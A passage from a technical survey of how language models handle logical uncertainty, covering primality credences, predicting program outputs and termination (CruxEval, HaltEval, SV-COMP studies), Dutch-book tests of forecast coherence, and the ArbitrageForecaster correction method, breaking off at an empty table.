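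The tester could then compare the model's average credence that a number is prime across groups of numbers. The average should be zero for numbers ending in 4. For numbers ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9, it should be 3.6% if the model has checked only the last digit, and 5.4% if it has also ruled out divisibility by 3. Limited computation would hardly justify giving multiples of 3 the same credence as other numbers, since checking for divisibility by 3 only requires adding 30 digits.

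Giving a model tools changes what the test measures. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) gives models a function that reports whether a number is prime, and its hard questions use five- or six-digit numbers. With that function, even a 30-digit question requires no judgement about probability. The tester should ask for a credence before the model may call the function and again after the call, when the only sensible answers are 0 and 1. Without tools, the tester should fix and record the length of the reasoning, because a model that correctly works through several rounds of Miller–Rabin is justified in being nearly certain.

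Asking for whole percentages could hide a good credence, because 1.44% rounds to 1% and the 0.14% that suits a 300-digit number rounds to 0. Asking for odds, such as "one in 700", avoids this. The model should give its odds before any yes or no, so that an answer it has already written doesn't influence them.

The tester should also record the token probability of "yes", since *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) treats token probabilities and the probabilities a model prints as separate measurements. If the printed odds follow the table while the token probability of "yes" stays close to zero, the model may have sensible credences and be giving its best guess when it has to choose.

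## Tests on program outputs and termination

A program's text and input determine everything it will print, so a reasoner that has both can be uncertain about the output only because it hasn't worked through the steps. Predicting a long computation without running it is therefore the clearest case of logical uncertainty. The prime number theorem gives a sensible credence that a random number is prime, but no theorem gives one for what an arbitrary program will do. Researchers have mostly scored models' answers as right or wrong, so we have to infer the models' credences from when they decline to answer and how often their repeated answers agree.

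### Why no algorithm decides termination

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program ever stops. Suppose a program H could do this. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program P and uses H to find out whether P would stop if given its own text as input. If H reports that P would stop, D loops forever. Otherwise D stops. When D is given its own text, it loops if H reports that it stops, and stops if H reports that it loops. H is wrong either way, so no such program exists.

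An algorithm could still be right about most of the programs people write. A loop that adds 2 to x for as long as x is even will obviously never stop if x starts out even. Other short loops are harder to analyze. One starts with a positive whole number, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Nobody has proved that this loop stops for every starting number.

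Running a program can confirm that it stops on a given input, but no finite amount of running can confirm by itself that it never will. Someone who has watched a program run for an hour needs either a proof or a credence. (If every program in an easily generated sequence stops, a logical inductor learns to expect this long before it could run them.)

### Predicting what a program returns

CruxEval, a common test, gives a model a short Python function and an input, and the model must predict what the function returns. *CWM* (2025), a report by Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team, describes results for the team's 32-billion-parameter Code World Model (CWM). Its training included line-by-line records of more than 120 million Python functions as they ran. CWM predicted 66.6% of outputs correctly when it answered immediately and 94.3% when it reasoned first. When it instead wrote out the values of the variables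 after each line, it predicted 87.7% correctly and used fewer than half as many tokens as when it reasoned first.

Training on records of running programs seems to have improved the model's predictions. In a comparison of smaller models with 8 billion parameters, adding these records to the training data raised the share of outputs predicted correctly from 44.6% to 73.9%. This is what we would expect from amortized inference.

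These figures don't measure whether CWM could identify the outputs it was likely to get wrong. As of 2026, no study of output prediction seems to report confidence alongside accuracy, but there are results on related tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had models estimate their probability of solving each of 1,140 Python coding tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. For these single-step tasks, the study used only non-reasoning models or models with reasoning switched off, because a reasoning model could solve the task in its hidden chain of thought before stating a probability.

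ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested the stated confidence of 15 frontier models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, some of them on high-precision mathematics. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several had worse Brier scores than a guesser that picks answers at random and reports its true chance of being right. High accuracy on CruxEval is therefore weak evidence of sensible credences.

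### HaltEval

The FAIR team also built HaltEval-prelim, a set of 230 small Python programs, half of which stop on every input. A language model translated them from C programs with known answers, and the team checked by hand that the answers still held. The tested model must either claim that a program always stops or name an input on which it runs forever.

| Model | Immediate answer | Prompted chain of thought | Trained reasoning |
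|---|---|---|---|
| CWM | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.43 | 0.48 | |

When they answered immediately, all three models scored below the 0.50 that always answering "stops" would get. One reason may be that a claim of non-termination gets no credit without a suitable input. The scores may also be slightly too high because, for a program known to be non-terminating, the scorer accepts any input on which the program is still running after five seconds, even if it would have stopped later.

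The team had expected the task to be difficult. They warn against reading too much into the 0.94, because the programs are short and real software has hundreds or thousands of terminating loops for every one that runs forever. Suppose a model is right about 94% of each kind, and one loop in 1,000 runs forever. Out of 100,000 loops, it would correctly flag 94 and wrongly flag 5,994, so only 1.5% of the loops it flagged would run forever. A model that learned its confidence on a balanced set would be badly miscalibrated on real software.

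### The SV-COMP study

In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, of five models on 2,328 C programs. The programs come from the 2025 International Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP), in which research groups compare tools that prove facts about programs. They average about 6,000 tokens, and the longest has nearly 97,000. A program counts as terminating only if it stops on all possible inputs, and 65.6% of these do. Four of the models reason before they answer, but GPT-4o, the baseline, does not. All five date from 2025 or earlier.

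A model classifies each program as terminating, non-terminating or "unknown". If it classifies a program as non-terminating, it must also supply a witness, which is a graph of program states containing a cycle that the program could follow forever. For the loop that adds 2 to an even x, the graph would lead from the start of the program to the top of the loop, through the addition and back to the top. The verification tool UAutomizer then checks whether the program could follow that path.

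The table gives F1 scores for single answers. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of a model's verdicts of one kind that are right and the share of programs of that kind that the model identifies.

| Model | F1, terminating | F1, non-terminating | Correct non-termination verdicts with a valid witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 40.7% |
| CWM | 0.91 | 0.80 | 30.6% |
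| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.49 | 27.3% |

Always answering "terminates" would give F1 scores of 0.79 for terminating programs and 0 for non-terminating ones, so the reasoning models did much more than follow the base rate. They did worse on long programs. The terminating programs that GPT-5 judged correctly averaged about 4,400 tokens, while the non-terminating ones it wrongly called terminating averaged about 13,500.

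### When a verdict is worth the risk

SV-COMP's scoring rule tests credence because it penalises wrong verdicts heavily. A correct verdict of termination earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 32. A correct verdict of non-termination earns 1 point if the witness is valid and 0 otherwise, and a wrong one loses 16. An answer of "unknown" scores 0.

If a model's credence that a program terminates is p, answering "terminates" has an expected score of 2p − 32(1 − p), which is above zero only if p is greater than 32/34, or 94.1%. Answering that it doesn't terminate has an expected score of qv − 16(1 − q), where q is the model's credence that the program doesn't terminate and v is the chance that its witness is valid in that case. This is above zero only if q is greater than 16/(16 + v), which is 94.1% if the witness is sure to be valid and 97.5% at GPT-5's validity rate of about 41%. A model like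 GPT-5 should therefore answer "unknown" whenever its credence in termination is between about 2.5% and 94.1%.

GPT-5 answered "unknown" only 0.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 0.3%. This doesn't show that they were nearly certain about all the other programs, because the prompt didn't include the point values. It stated only that wrong answers lose points, that wrongly answering "terminates" loses the most, and that "unknown" has no penalty. A fairer test would state the point values and vary them. With a penalty of 2 instead of 32, the threshold would drop to 50%, and a model with usable credences should answer "unknown" much less often.

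GPT-4o scored −5,145, so it would have done better by answering "unknown" every time. Qwen3-32B scored only 225, despite an F1 score of 0.90 on terminating programs.

### Ten samples as a crude credence

Sultan and colleagues also drew ten of a model's answers for each program, kept the verdict if all ten agreed, and otherwise recorded "unknown".

| Model | Score, single answer | Score, unanimity rule | "Unknown", single answer | "Unknown", unanimity rule |
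|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3,211 | 3,520 | 0.5% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2,737 | 3,448 | 0.3% | 8% |
| CWM | 1,491 | 3,129 | 6% | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B | 225 | 2,895 | 2% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | −5,145 | 546 | 26% | 30% |

The maximum score is 4,079, and the competition's best tools, PROTON and UAutomizer, scored 3,685 and 3,334. Small differences between these scores mean little, partly because the tools ran under different computing limits and partly because the score weights four categories equally. The smallest category has 34 programs and the largest has about 1,800, so a mistake in the smallest counts more than 50 times as much.

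Every model gained points under the unanimity rule. Changing a verdict of termination to "unknown" gains 32 points if the verdict was wrong and loses 2 if it was right, so it raises the total if more than one in 17 of the changed verdicts were wrong. F1 scores, which count "unknown" as a mistake, mostly fell. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, gained 711 points, but its F1 on non-terminating programs fell from 0.96 to 0.89.

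Agreement between verdicts is evidence that they are correct. The F1 scores and the rates of "unknown" imply that about 12% of Qwen3-32B's single verdicts were wrong, but only about 1% of its unanimous ones. This estimate assumes that F1 counts an "unknown" as the opposite verdict, which fits the published figures. The unanimous verdicts' accuracy of about 99% is above the 94.1% threshold.

This is still far from showing that the models are calibrated. The rule separates unanimous verdicts from all others, and the study doesn't report how often a verdict was right when seven or eight of the ten samples supported it. Ten samples also give only a rough estimate of how often a model would give each answer. A model that would answer "terminates" 80% of the time produces ten such answers in a row about 11% of the time. The rule also ignores samples that answer "unknown", so one verdict and nine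 "unknown" answers would apparently count as unanimous.

Agreement also cannot reveal a mistake that a model makes every time. GPT-5 failed on about 15% of the multi-threaded programs, mostly by wrongly reporting non-termination, but on only 1.3% of the largest subgroup. If all the multi-threaded failures were false alarms, they would lower its score by an average of 2.4 points per multi-threaded program, while right answers on the others could raise it by at most 1.7. A reasoner that knew its accuracy on multi-threaded programs would answer "unknown" for all of them unless it could tell which ones it had misjudged.

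In *Code-MUE*, Ren, Xue and colleagues (2026) also distinguish measuring uncertainty from calibrating it. They had eight models write several programs for each task, ran the programs and measured how much their behaviour differed. On several benchmarks, this disagreement separated correct programs from incorrect ones with an AUROC above 0.85. Turning such a measure into a probability also requires comparing it with how often the answers were right.

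### Right verdicts without valid proofs

In logical induction, the prices of theorems that follow an easy pattern approach 1 before the deductive process has proved them. GPT-5 showed what looks like a finite version of this when judging whether programs terminate. It identified nearly all of the non-terminating programs but produced a valid proof for only about two in five of those it identified.

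The resemblance is loose, because existing tools can find many of these proofs. PROTON and UAutomizer score well with 15 minutes of computing time per program, and a checker can confirm a good witness in under a second. A model may also have found a sound informal argument in its chain of thought and then failed to express it as a graph. To show that a model outpaces deduction, we would need programs on which it reaches reliable verdicts with much less computation than any known method needs to find a proof.

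The study also measures the gap only for non-termination. The competition requires no witness for a verdict of termination, as Beyer and Strejček (2025) explain in *Improvements in Software Verification and Witness Validation*, so nobody checked whether the models could prove those verdicts. Even for non-termination, proof adds little to the score. A system that got every verdict right but never produced a valid witness would score about 3,500, more than UAutomizer and almost as much as GPT-5 under the unanimity rule.

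The witness format accounts for some of the gap. About 25% of CWM's outputs broke the formatting rules, and few of the other models' outputs did, but even a well-formed graph can be hard to get right. Sultan and colleagues therefore took 40 short non-terminating programs and asked three models for a simple condition on the inputs, such as "x is negative and y is zero", that describes exactly when the program runs forever. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 87% of attempts, compared with 80% when it had to produce a graph. CWM and Qwen3-32B improved by similar amounts. On 40 further programs with products and squares in their conditions, Claude scored 77%.

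So the simpler format helped by only seven or eight percentage points. Program length seems to matter more, since Claude's graphs were valid for 80% of attempts on the short programs but for only 41% of its correct verdicts across the whole set. The test was also stricter than the competition because it used only UAutomizer to check witnesses, whereas the competition accepts a witness if any of several checkers confirms it. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) reports that the competition now supports a newer format for witnesses of non-termination and, on a trial basis, for proofs of termination. A repeat study could use the trial format to look for the same gap among terminating programs.

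### Surface cues and familiar programs

The models might recognise what non-terminating programs look like without working out what they do. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) describes this problem in models that classify code. They can be accurate by relying on words or syntax that happened to go with certain labels in training, and then be confidently wrong when the answer depends on subtler behaviour. As evidence against this, GPT-4o did far worse than the reasoning models, although it had the same cues available. Sultan and colleagues also report that renaming functions and variables didn't lower scores, but this test used the small HaltEval programs, and renaming leaves the code's structure intact.

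The models may also have seen the programs before, because SV-COMP keeps its programs and their expected answers in a public repository. Familiarity can raise confidence. *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026) trained a model on the reverse task of finding a program that produces a given output, together with a calibrator that estimates the probability of each prediction. The calibrator assigned much higher probabilities when the correct program matched one from the training data.

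Sultan and colleagues argue that memorisation is unlikely to explain their results. Their best evidence is the success with input conditions, a format that did not exist online, but this evidence covers only a small set of mostly simple programs. They also cite the lower scores on long programs and the many invalid witnesses. Neither seems convincing, because long programs are harder to memorise as well as to analyse, and a model that had memorised only the verdicts would also give right answers with invalid witnesses.

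Pairs of new programs that look almost identical but differ in whether they stop would test both explanations. For example, the loop that adds 2 to x while x is even would stop after at most one step if it added 1 instead. A model that relies on appearance or memory should give both versions about the same probability of stopping, while a model that follows the computation should give them very different probabilities. Sultan and colleagues leave systematic tests with rewritten and newly generated programs to future work.

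## Contradictions among a model's forecasts

Researchers can test a model's forecasts for contradictions before the outcomes are known. If a model gives a 60% chance that something will happen and a 55% chance that it won't, the two figures can't both be right. To measure such contradictions, researchers ask a model logically related questions and calculate how much a bettor could be certain of winning by betting at the model's odds. Most of the questions so far concern events in the world, such as elections and share prices, rather than mathematics.

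### What a contradiction is worth

If a model prices a $1 ticket on a claim at 60 cents and one on its negation at 55 cents, a bettor who sells it both tickets is sure to gain 15 cents. At fixed prices, the bettor could sell any number of pairs, so even the smallest contradiction would yield unlimited profit. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) avoids this by treating the model as a market maker whose prices move as the bettor trades. A bettor who moves the price of a claim from q to p earns ln p − ln q dollars if the claim is true and ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − q) if it is false. These earnings equal the improvement in log score, so a bettor who moves the price away from the truth loses money.

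Let a be the model's credence in A and b its credence in not-A. The bettor moves the price of A to p and the price of not-A to 1 − p. The total profit is

2 ln p − ln a − ln(1 − b) if A is true,
2 ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − a) − ln b if A is false.

The first expression rises with p and the second falls, so the guaranteed profit is greatest where they are equal. This happens when

p/(1 − p) = √(a(1 − b)) / √((1 − a)b),

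and putting this p back into either expression gives a guaranteed profit of

V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

For credences of 0.60 in A and 0.55 in not-A, the square roots are √0.27 = 0.520 and √0.22 = 0.469. The bettor moves the price of A to 0.526 and the price of not-A to 0.474, and gains about 2.3 cents whether or not A is true. If the credences add up to 1, the roots are a and 1 − a, so the profit is zero.

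Near even odds, the profit is roughly the square of the excess, so here it is about 0.15² = 0.0225. Paleka and colleagues count a set of answers as a failure if the profit is at least one cent, which is about what credences of 0.50 and 0.60 would yield. A ten-point gap yields a larger profit when the credences are near 0 and 1. For example, credences of 0.89 and 0.01, which sum to 0.90, yield 5.7 cents. This seems reasonable, because raising a probability from 1% to 11% changes the odds far more than raising it from 50% to 60%.

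The same formula works for two wordings of one question, with the credence for the second wording in place of 1 − b. A model that answers 70% to one wording and 40% to the other loses 9.5 cents.

### Searching for every contradiction at once

The formula above tests one relation at a time. A linear program, a standard method for optimizing under linear constraints, can find the most profitable combination of bets on a whole set of claims. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) first list every outcome that the claims distinguish. The program then calculates how many tickets to buy or sell on each claim, up to one ticket in total, to maximize the profit in the worst outcome. Prices stay fixed, and the one-ticket limit keeps the profit finite.

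In one example, z is a stock's return on the next trading day divided by the standard deviation of its recent returns. A model gave a credence of 0.4000 that z would be between −1 and 0, 0.3833 that it would be between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 that it would be between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges together make up the wide one, so their credences should add up to 0.8167, but they add up to 0.7833. The best betting plan for exploiting this mismatch stakes a third of a ticket on each claim.

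| Bet | Cash at the start | Payout if z is between −1 and 0 | Payout if z is between 0 and 1 | Payout otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 1/3 ticket on "−1 to 0" | −$0.1333 | $0.3333 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy 1/3 ticket on "0 to 1" | −$0.1278 | 0 | $0.3333 | 0 |
| Sell 1/3 ticket on "−1 to 1" | $0.2722 | −$0.3333 | −$0.3333 | 0 |
| Total | $0.0111 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bettor keeps 1.1 cents in every outcome, and the same number measures how far the answers are from coherence. Raising the first two credences by 0.0111 and lowering the third by 0.0111 would remove the contradiction, and no set of smaller changes would do so.

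Profits under the two measures aren't comparable. For credences of 0.60 and 0.55, the linear program gives a profit of 7.5 cents from selling half a ticket on each claim, while the logarithmic measure gives 2.3 cents.

Andrews and Sarkar applied the linear program to 15 models. They showed each model the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked for the probability that the next return would fall in some range. Four basic ranges can be combined into 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible. The models answered a separate question about each event for each of 100 combinations of stock and date.

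### Which relations fail

In 2023, Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 one-sentence forecasting questions. Paleka and colleagues report that the models gave contradictory forecasts even for a question and its negation. Their 2024 study extended the tests to ten logical relations between questions. Its questions came from two forecasting sites and from news articles, and all concerned events after the models' training data ended. GPT-4o wrote the related questions, and the models answered each one in a separate conversation.

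The table gives results on seven of the relations for o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. P stands for the model's credence.

| Relation | Rule | Failures, forecasting sites | Failures, news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 52% |
| Paraphrase | Both wordings get the same credence | 56% | 53% |
| "And" with "or" | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 65% | 57% |
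| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 66% |
| Total probability | P(A) = P(B)P(A given B) + P(not B)P(A given not B) | 47% | 45% |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) is at most P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 24% | 23% |
| Implication | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 27% | 18% |

Conjunction and implication look easiest, but their rules are also the most lenient. If a model gives A and B 50% each, the conjunction rule allows any credence from 0 to 50% in "A and B", while the negation rule allows only 50% in "not A", within the tolerance. None of the exact rules in the table is clearly the hardest. Of these, the conditional rule was broken least often on questions from the forecasting sites and most often on questions from the news.

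Freedman and Toni tested seven models, up to GPT-4o, on claims of uncertain truth, such as the claim that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people. Their dataset pairs each of 517 claims with its negation, a more specific version and a more general version. When asked directly for a number, the models gave a claim and its negation probabilities that added up to below 90% or above 110% in 72% of cases on average, and GPT-4o did so in 59%. The models gave the more specific claim a lower probability than the original only 58% of the time, but some of the other cases may have been ties, which also counted as failures.

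A model can also satisfy an exact rule of probability just by stating confidences close to 1. Matta and colleagues used questions that take two steps to answer, where confidence in the final answer should equal confidence in the first step times confidence in the second step given the first. Their 30-billion-parameter model's stated confidences missed this by 0.06 on average, while confidences based on agreement among its samples missed by 0.26. The stated confidences did well because nearly all of them were close to 1, and so were their products. But they did badly when the model's samples gave several different answers to one factual question. The stated confidences in those answers should have added up to 1, but their sum was off by about 5 on average.

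The elicitation method can reverse the direction of the error. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) used 160 texts, each with exactly one correct label out of three, and asked models whether each label was right and whether it was not right. The probabilities of "yes" to the two questions should add up to 1. For Jev, a decision model that returns a probability directly, the sum was off by 0.064 on average. For Qwen3.8-27B, an open model tested with its reasoning switched off, it was off by 0.122 when the model stated probabilities and by 0.293 when the researchers read the probabilities of its first token. Qwen's stated probabilities added up to 1.05 on average, but its token probabilities added up to only 0.74 and favoured "no" to both questions in 196 of 480 pairs.

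Jev did worse when there were more alternatives. Its credences in the three labels added up to 1.14 on average. Psychologists have found a similar pattern in people, whose probabilities for a claim and its negation tend to add up to about 1, but whose probabilities for three or more exclusive possibilities tend to add up to more than 1. Qwen's token probabilities for the three labels added up to 0.71, so not all language models show this pattern.

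A model's forecasts can also contradict each other across related events. Adding questions to a set can never lower the linear program's profit, so Andrews and Sarkar kept the number of events fixed and varied only how closely the events were related. Closely related events raised the profit from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, by about 0.1 cents for events involving two stocks and 0.2 cents for events spanning two days. For comparison, the average profit from the model's forecasts on the 14 basic events was 0.2 cents.

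### Answers from separate conversations

A model starts each conversation afresh, so its answers in different conversations may not come from one set of beliefs. Andrews and Sarkar's results give this some support. When they put all 14 questions in one prompt, the profit from GPT-OSS-120B fell to about what rounding would produce. Asking about an event and its complement together also lowered the profit.

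This explains the contradictions but hardly excuses them, because the model could have worked out the same four probabilities from the same 60 returns each time, one for each basic range, and derived its answer from those. People also ask their questions in separate conversations, so they need the answers to be coherent across conversations.

The near-perfect result from the single prompt is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that has just written 0.40 and 0.38 for two ranges can add them when it reaches the combined range. The model must know the rule to do this, but it might not give 0.40 again if asked separately. Asking questions together also doesn't help every system. When Li and colleagues sent Jev all ten questions about a text in one request, its average error on negation stayed at 0.064.

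The objection is also hard to reconcile with an experiment in which Andrews and Sarkar added an irrelevant remark to the prompts for GPT-OSS-120B. All 14 prompts in a set contained the same remark, so the model had the same information each time. One remark was "I had coffee this morning, by the way," and another mentioned that the user's phone battery was at 70%. Most of the remarks significantly raised the profit, in some cases as much as tenfold. The largest increases came from a remark that the user felt optimistic about the stock and from one in which the user admitted knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%.

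A user's remark that their gut feeling is 70% could make a model's forecasts contradict each other if it pulls every answer towards 70%. Suppose the model would have given an event 0.30 and its complement 0.70. If the remark moves each answer a quarter of the way to 0.70, they become 0.40 and 0.70, which add up to 1.10. A coherent reasoner might reasonably give some weight to the user's view, but it couldn't apply that view to both an event and its complement.

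### How much of the profit is noise

If a model's answers to a question and to its negation each average 50% and vary independently with a standard deviation of five percentage points, about 16% of the pairs will fail Paleka and colleagues' one-cent test by chance.

To allow for this, Paleka and colleagues also compared each model with an imaginary forecaster that estimates every probability from 400 simulated worlds and would rarely be off by more than 2.58 standard deviations. Credences of 0.60 in a statement and 0.55 in its negation are off by about 4.3 standard deviations. By this measure, o1-mini failed the negation test slightly more often than before, on 61% of questions from the forecasting sites and 56% of those from the news. But Paleka and colleagues chose the figure of 400 as a tolerance and did not base it on how much o1-mini's answers varied.

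Sampling noise matters even more when agreement among samples serves as the credence. Matta and colleagues report that on 31% of their two-step questions, the model was more confident in its answer to the whole question than in its answer to the second step alone, even though the prompt for the second step supplied the correct answer to the first. This figure apparently includes differences of any size. If a model would give its usual answer to each question 75% of the time, and we drew 16 samples for each, agreement would be higher on the whole question about 42% of the time. So we can't tell from the 31% alone how often the model's underlying probabilities were in the wrong order.

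Later studies measured the noise by repeating questions. GPT-OSS-120B answered 95% of Andrews and Sarkar's questions identically in all five repeats, and averaging the repeats lowered the profit only modestly. Li and colleagues estimated that if a coherent system's answers varied as much as Jev's, noise alone would make it miss the negation rule by 0.013, about a fifth of the error they observed. For Qwen's token probabilities, noise could account for 0.006 of the 0.293 error.

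Repeating a prompt word for word does not reveal how sensitive a model is to wording. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, therefore asked some questions in three wordings while testing seven frontier models on the law of total probability. In one of his examples, several news sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close. Each source is either careful or careless, and the prompt gives their track records. Separate conversations ask for the probability that the plant will close, the probability that one particular source is careful, and the probability of closure in each case. The correct answers satisfy

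0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307,

where 0.258 is the probability that the source is careful, 0.114 and 0.374 are the probabilities of closure if it is careful or careless, and 0.307 is the overall probability of closure.

A model's gap is the difference between its direct answer and the answer implied by its other credences. Potash measures it in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). On this scale, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%. The persistent gap in the table is an estimate of the gap that remains after removing the variation between wordings. It can exceed the average gap because it is a root mean square over a smaller set of questions.

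| Model | Average gap, log-odds | Average gap, percentage points | Persistent gap, log-odds (95% interval) | Reasoning tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 4,400 |
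| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 1,100 |

The average gap of the least coherent model is about 4.5 times that of the most coherent. Noise explains much of the gap for some models and little for others. GLM and Gemini have the same average gap, but GLM's answers mostly scatter around coherent values as the wording changes, so averaging over wordings should reduce its contradictions. Gemini's contradictions tend to remain. Potash found clear evidence of persistent contradictions in four of the seven models, though in GPT-6.1 Sol they were small.

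### Do contradictory models make worse forecasts?

Coherent forecasts can still be wrong, so whether contradictions indicate errors in practice is an empirical question.

Paleka and colleagues compared the size of each model's contradictions with its Brier score once the outcomes were known. For all ten relations combined, the correlation was 0.62 on questions from the forecasting sites and 0.49 on those from the news. The correlations were higher for the conditional rule alone, at 0.92 and 0.71. Negation was an unreliable predictor of the Brier score, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36.

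One reason for the difference may be that a model that answers 50% to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and total-probability tests but fails the conditional test, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. The correlations are based on at most 15 combinations of model and prompting method, and Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models may simply be better at both tasks. But general ability predicted accuracy less well. Error rates on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, had correlations of only 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier scores.

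For the newer models in Andrews and Sarkar's study, profit and Brier score were also strongly correlated, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But one model can be far more contradictory than another and only slightly less accurate, since the profits differed by a factor of almost 100 while the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

Contradictions also help identify which of a single model's answers are unreliable. Within each of Potash's seven models, questions with larger gaps between the direct answer and the answer implied by the model's other credences tended to have larger errors in the direct answer, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. The size of the gap also doesn't show which answer is closer to the truth. When the gap was large, the implied answer was closer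 64% of the time for Gemini and 28% of the time for Claude Haiku.

### Newer models

Newer models seem to do better on the simplest relations. For each of Potash's models, the typical set of credences in exclusive alternatives added up to within two percentage points of 100%, whereas o1-mini failed more than half of its negation tests in 2024. But Potash's prompts contained the relevant evidence, while o1-mini had to forecast real events from what it knew. Li and colleagues also cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 satisfied the negation rule almost perfectly. However, the token probabilities of Qwen3.8-27B, a recent model, show that a model can still break this rule badly when it answers without reasoning.

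Newer models are not always more coherent, even on identical questions. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest profit of the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested, making it more coherent by this measure than much newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest profit, at 19.9 cents. These results all come from one kind of question about stock returns, and the ranking might change with another prompt.

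Longer reasoning also did not reliably help in Potash's study. The two most coherent models wrote the least, and DeepSeek wrote about 40 times as much as GPT-6.1 Sol. Differences in training could explain this pattern, so Potash also compared three wordings of the same question within each model. The gaps were neither larger nor smaller with the wordings that led to more reasoning.

### From forecasts to mathematics

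Some of Potash's questions are close to cases of logical uncertainty, because the prompt states every relevant probability and the answer follows from the text. On the simplest of these calculations, such as the textile plant, every model's average gap was at most 0.055. On harder ones, where a claim was true only if several smaller claims were, the average gap ranged from 0.012 for GPT-6.1 Sol to 0.376 for Claude Haiku 5.5. So some models' forecasts contradict each other even when the task is only a calculation, with no vague evidence to interpret. The harder calculations came from only 20 items, however.

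The method also works on questions nobody knows the answers to. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about single-day returns two, five and ten years ahead and found guaranteed profits of 0.7 to 0.8 cents. One could ask a model about an open conjecture and its consequences in the same way.

The tester should change the linear program to list every outcome that a short check can't rule out, not just the one that is logically possible. This is in the spirit of Hacking's proposal about sure losses.

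A tester can give a model a random 30-digit number that is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. About 30% of such numbers have no prime factor below 1,000, and about 18% of that 30% are prime, so the model's credence that its number is prime should be 0.30 × 0.18, or about 5.4%. In separate conversations, the tester can ask for the model's credence that the number has no prime factor below 1,000, that it is prime if it has no such factor, and that it is prime. Under the conditional rule, which best tracked accuracy in forecasting, the product of the first two credences should equal the third. If the model answered 10%, 18% and 5%, the first two would imply 1.8% rather than 5%, and the tester could see the contradiction without factoring the number.

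## Attempts to make forecasts coherent

Models that contradict themselves more also tend to forecast worse, but removing the contradictions wouldn't necessarily improve their forecasts. To find out whether it would, researchers have corrected models' answers after the fact and trained models to contradict themselves less.

### ArbitrageForecaster

Paleka and colleagues built a program called ArbitrageForecaster that adjusts a model's answer to a question in three steps:

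1. A language model writes further questions that stand in a known logical relation to the original, such as its negation.
2. The forecasting model answers every question in a separate conversation.
3. The program finds the coherent credences that a bettor would move the prices to for the largest guaranteed profit in log score, and returns the one for the original question.

For a negation, the third step is an average. If the model gives A a probability of 0.60 and not-A 0.55, its second answer implies 0.45 for A. The program averages 0.60 and 0.45 in log-odds and returns 0.526. When it applies several rules in a row, it gives the running answer more weight each time, because that answer reflects more of the model's credences.

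One pass of the program doesn't guarantee coherence. Suppose a model answers 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a rewording of it and 0.7 to a rewording of the rewording. For the original question, the program averages the first two answers and gets about 0.55. For the first rewording, it averages the last two and gets about 0.65, so the two wordings still disagree. Running the program again on its own output is meant to fix this. Paleka and colleagues prove that if the credences converge to values strictly between 0 and 1 over repeated rounds, the bettor's profit goes to zero.

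Repetition is expensive because applying all ten of their rules once takes 49 model calls per question, and r rounds take 49^r calls. With GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, they estimated that one round would cost about 2 cents per question and four rounds about $2,500, so they tried only three of the rules with this model. The table gives results on questions from the news, with a bettor's average guaranteed profit in cents.

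| Rule applied four times | Negation | Paraphrase | Total probability | Conditional | Average of all ten rules | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
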